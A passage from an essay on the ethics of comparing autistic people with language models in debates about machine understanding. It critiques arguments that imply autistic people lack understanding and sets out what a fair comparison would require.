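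Keyes (2020) argues in *Automating autism* that the usual approaches to AI ethics overlook this kind of harm. They focus on personhood and agency, although others already treat many groups of people as if they had neither.

The strong conclusion of the argument from compensation is open to this charge even when worded politely, because the argument's premises imply that some autistic people do not understand others. That implication is insulting, which is a good reason to check the premises carefully before repeating them, although it does not make the argument false.

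The parity argument avoids that implication but can also be misused. An autistic woman who can explain her friend's grief understands it in that sense, whether or not any language model does. Yet "If this disqualifies the model, it disqualifies the person" can make her understanding sound doubtful until someone decides whether the model understands.

### What a fair use of autism requires

Psychologists have good reasons to study people who have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it, as they have done with blind people and people with facial paralysis. They can do this without treating them as less than human. If some autistic people do reach the usual answers in an unusual way, that is equally worth knowing.

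A fair comparison between autistic people and language models would specify which autistic people it covers, such as adults with typical IQs who score well on a test and show signs, on the same test, of reaching their answers differently from non-autistic people. It would not extend the result to autistic people in general. It would give a pass or a fail the same weight for everyone, and it would count autistic people's accounts of their own feelings as evidence. Researchers could question those accounts as they would anyone else's.

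A careful comparison would also use another example where that fits better, such as psychopathy for naming feelings without sharing them. The choice of metaphor can also depend on who is speaking. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the philosopher Ian Hacking notes that some autism communities play with the idea of being aliens, but he makes clear that he does not see autistic people that way.

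Autism research is most useful to AI researchers for its methods, such as conflict tests, which work whether or not a model resembles an autistic person.
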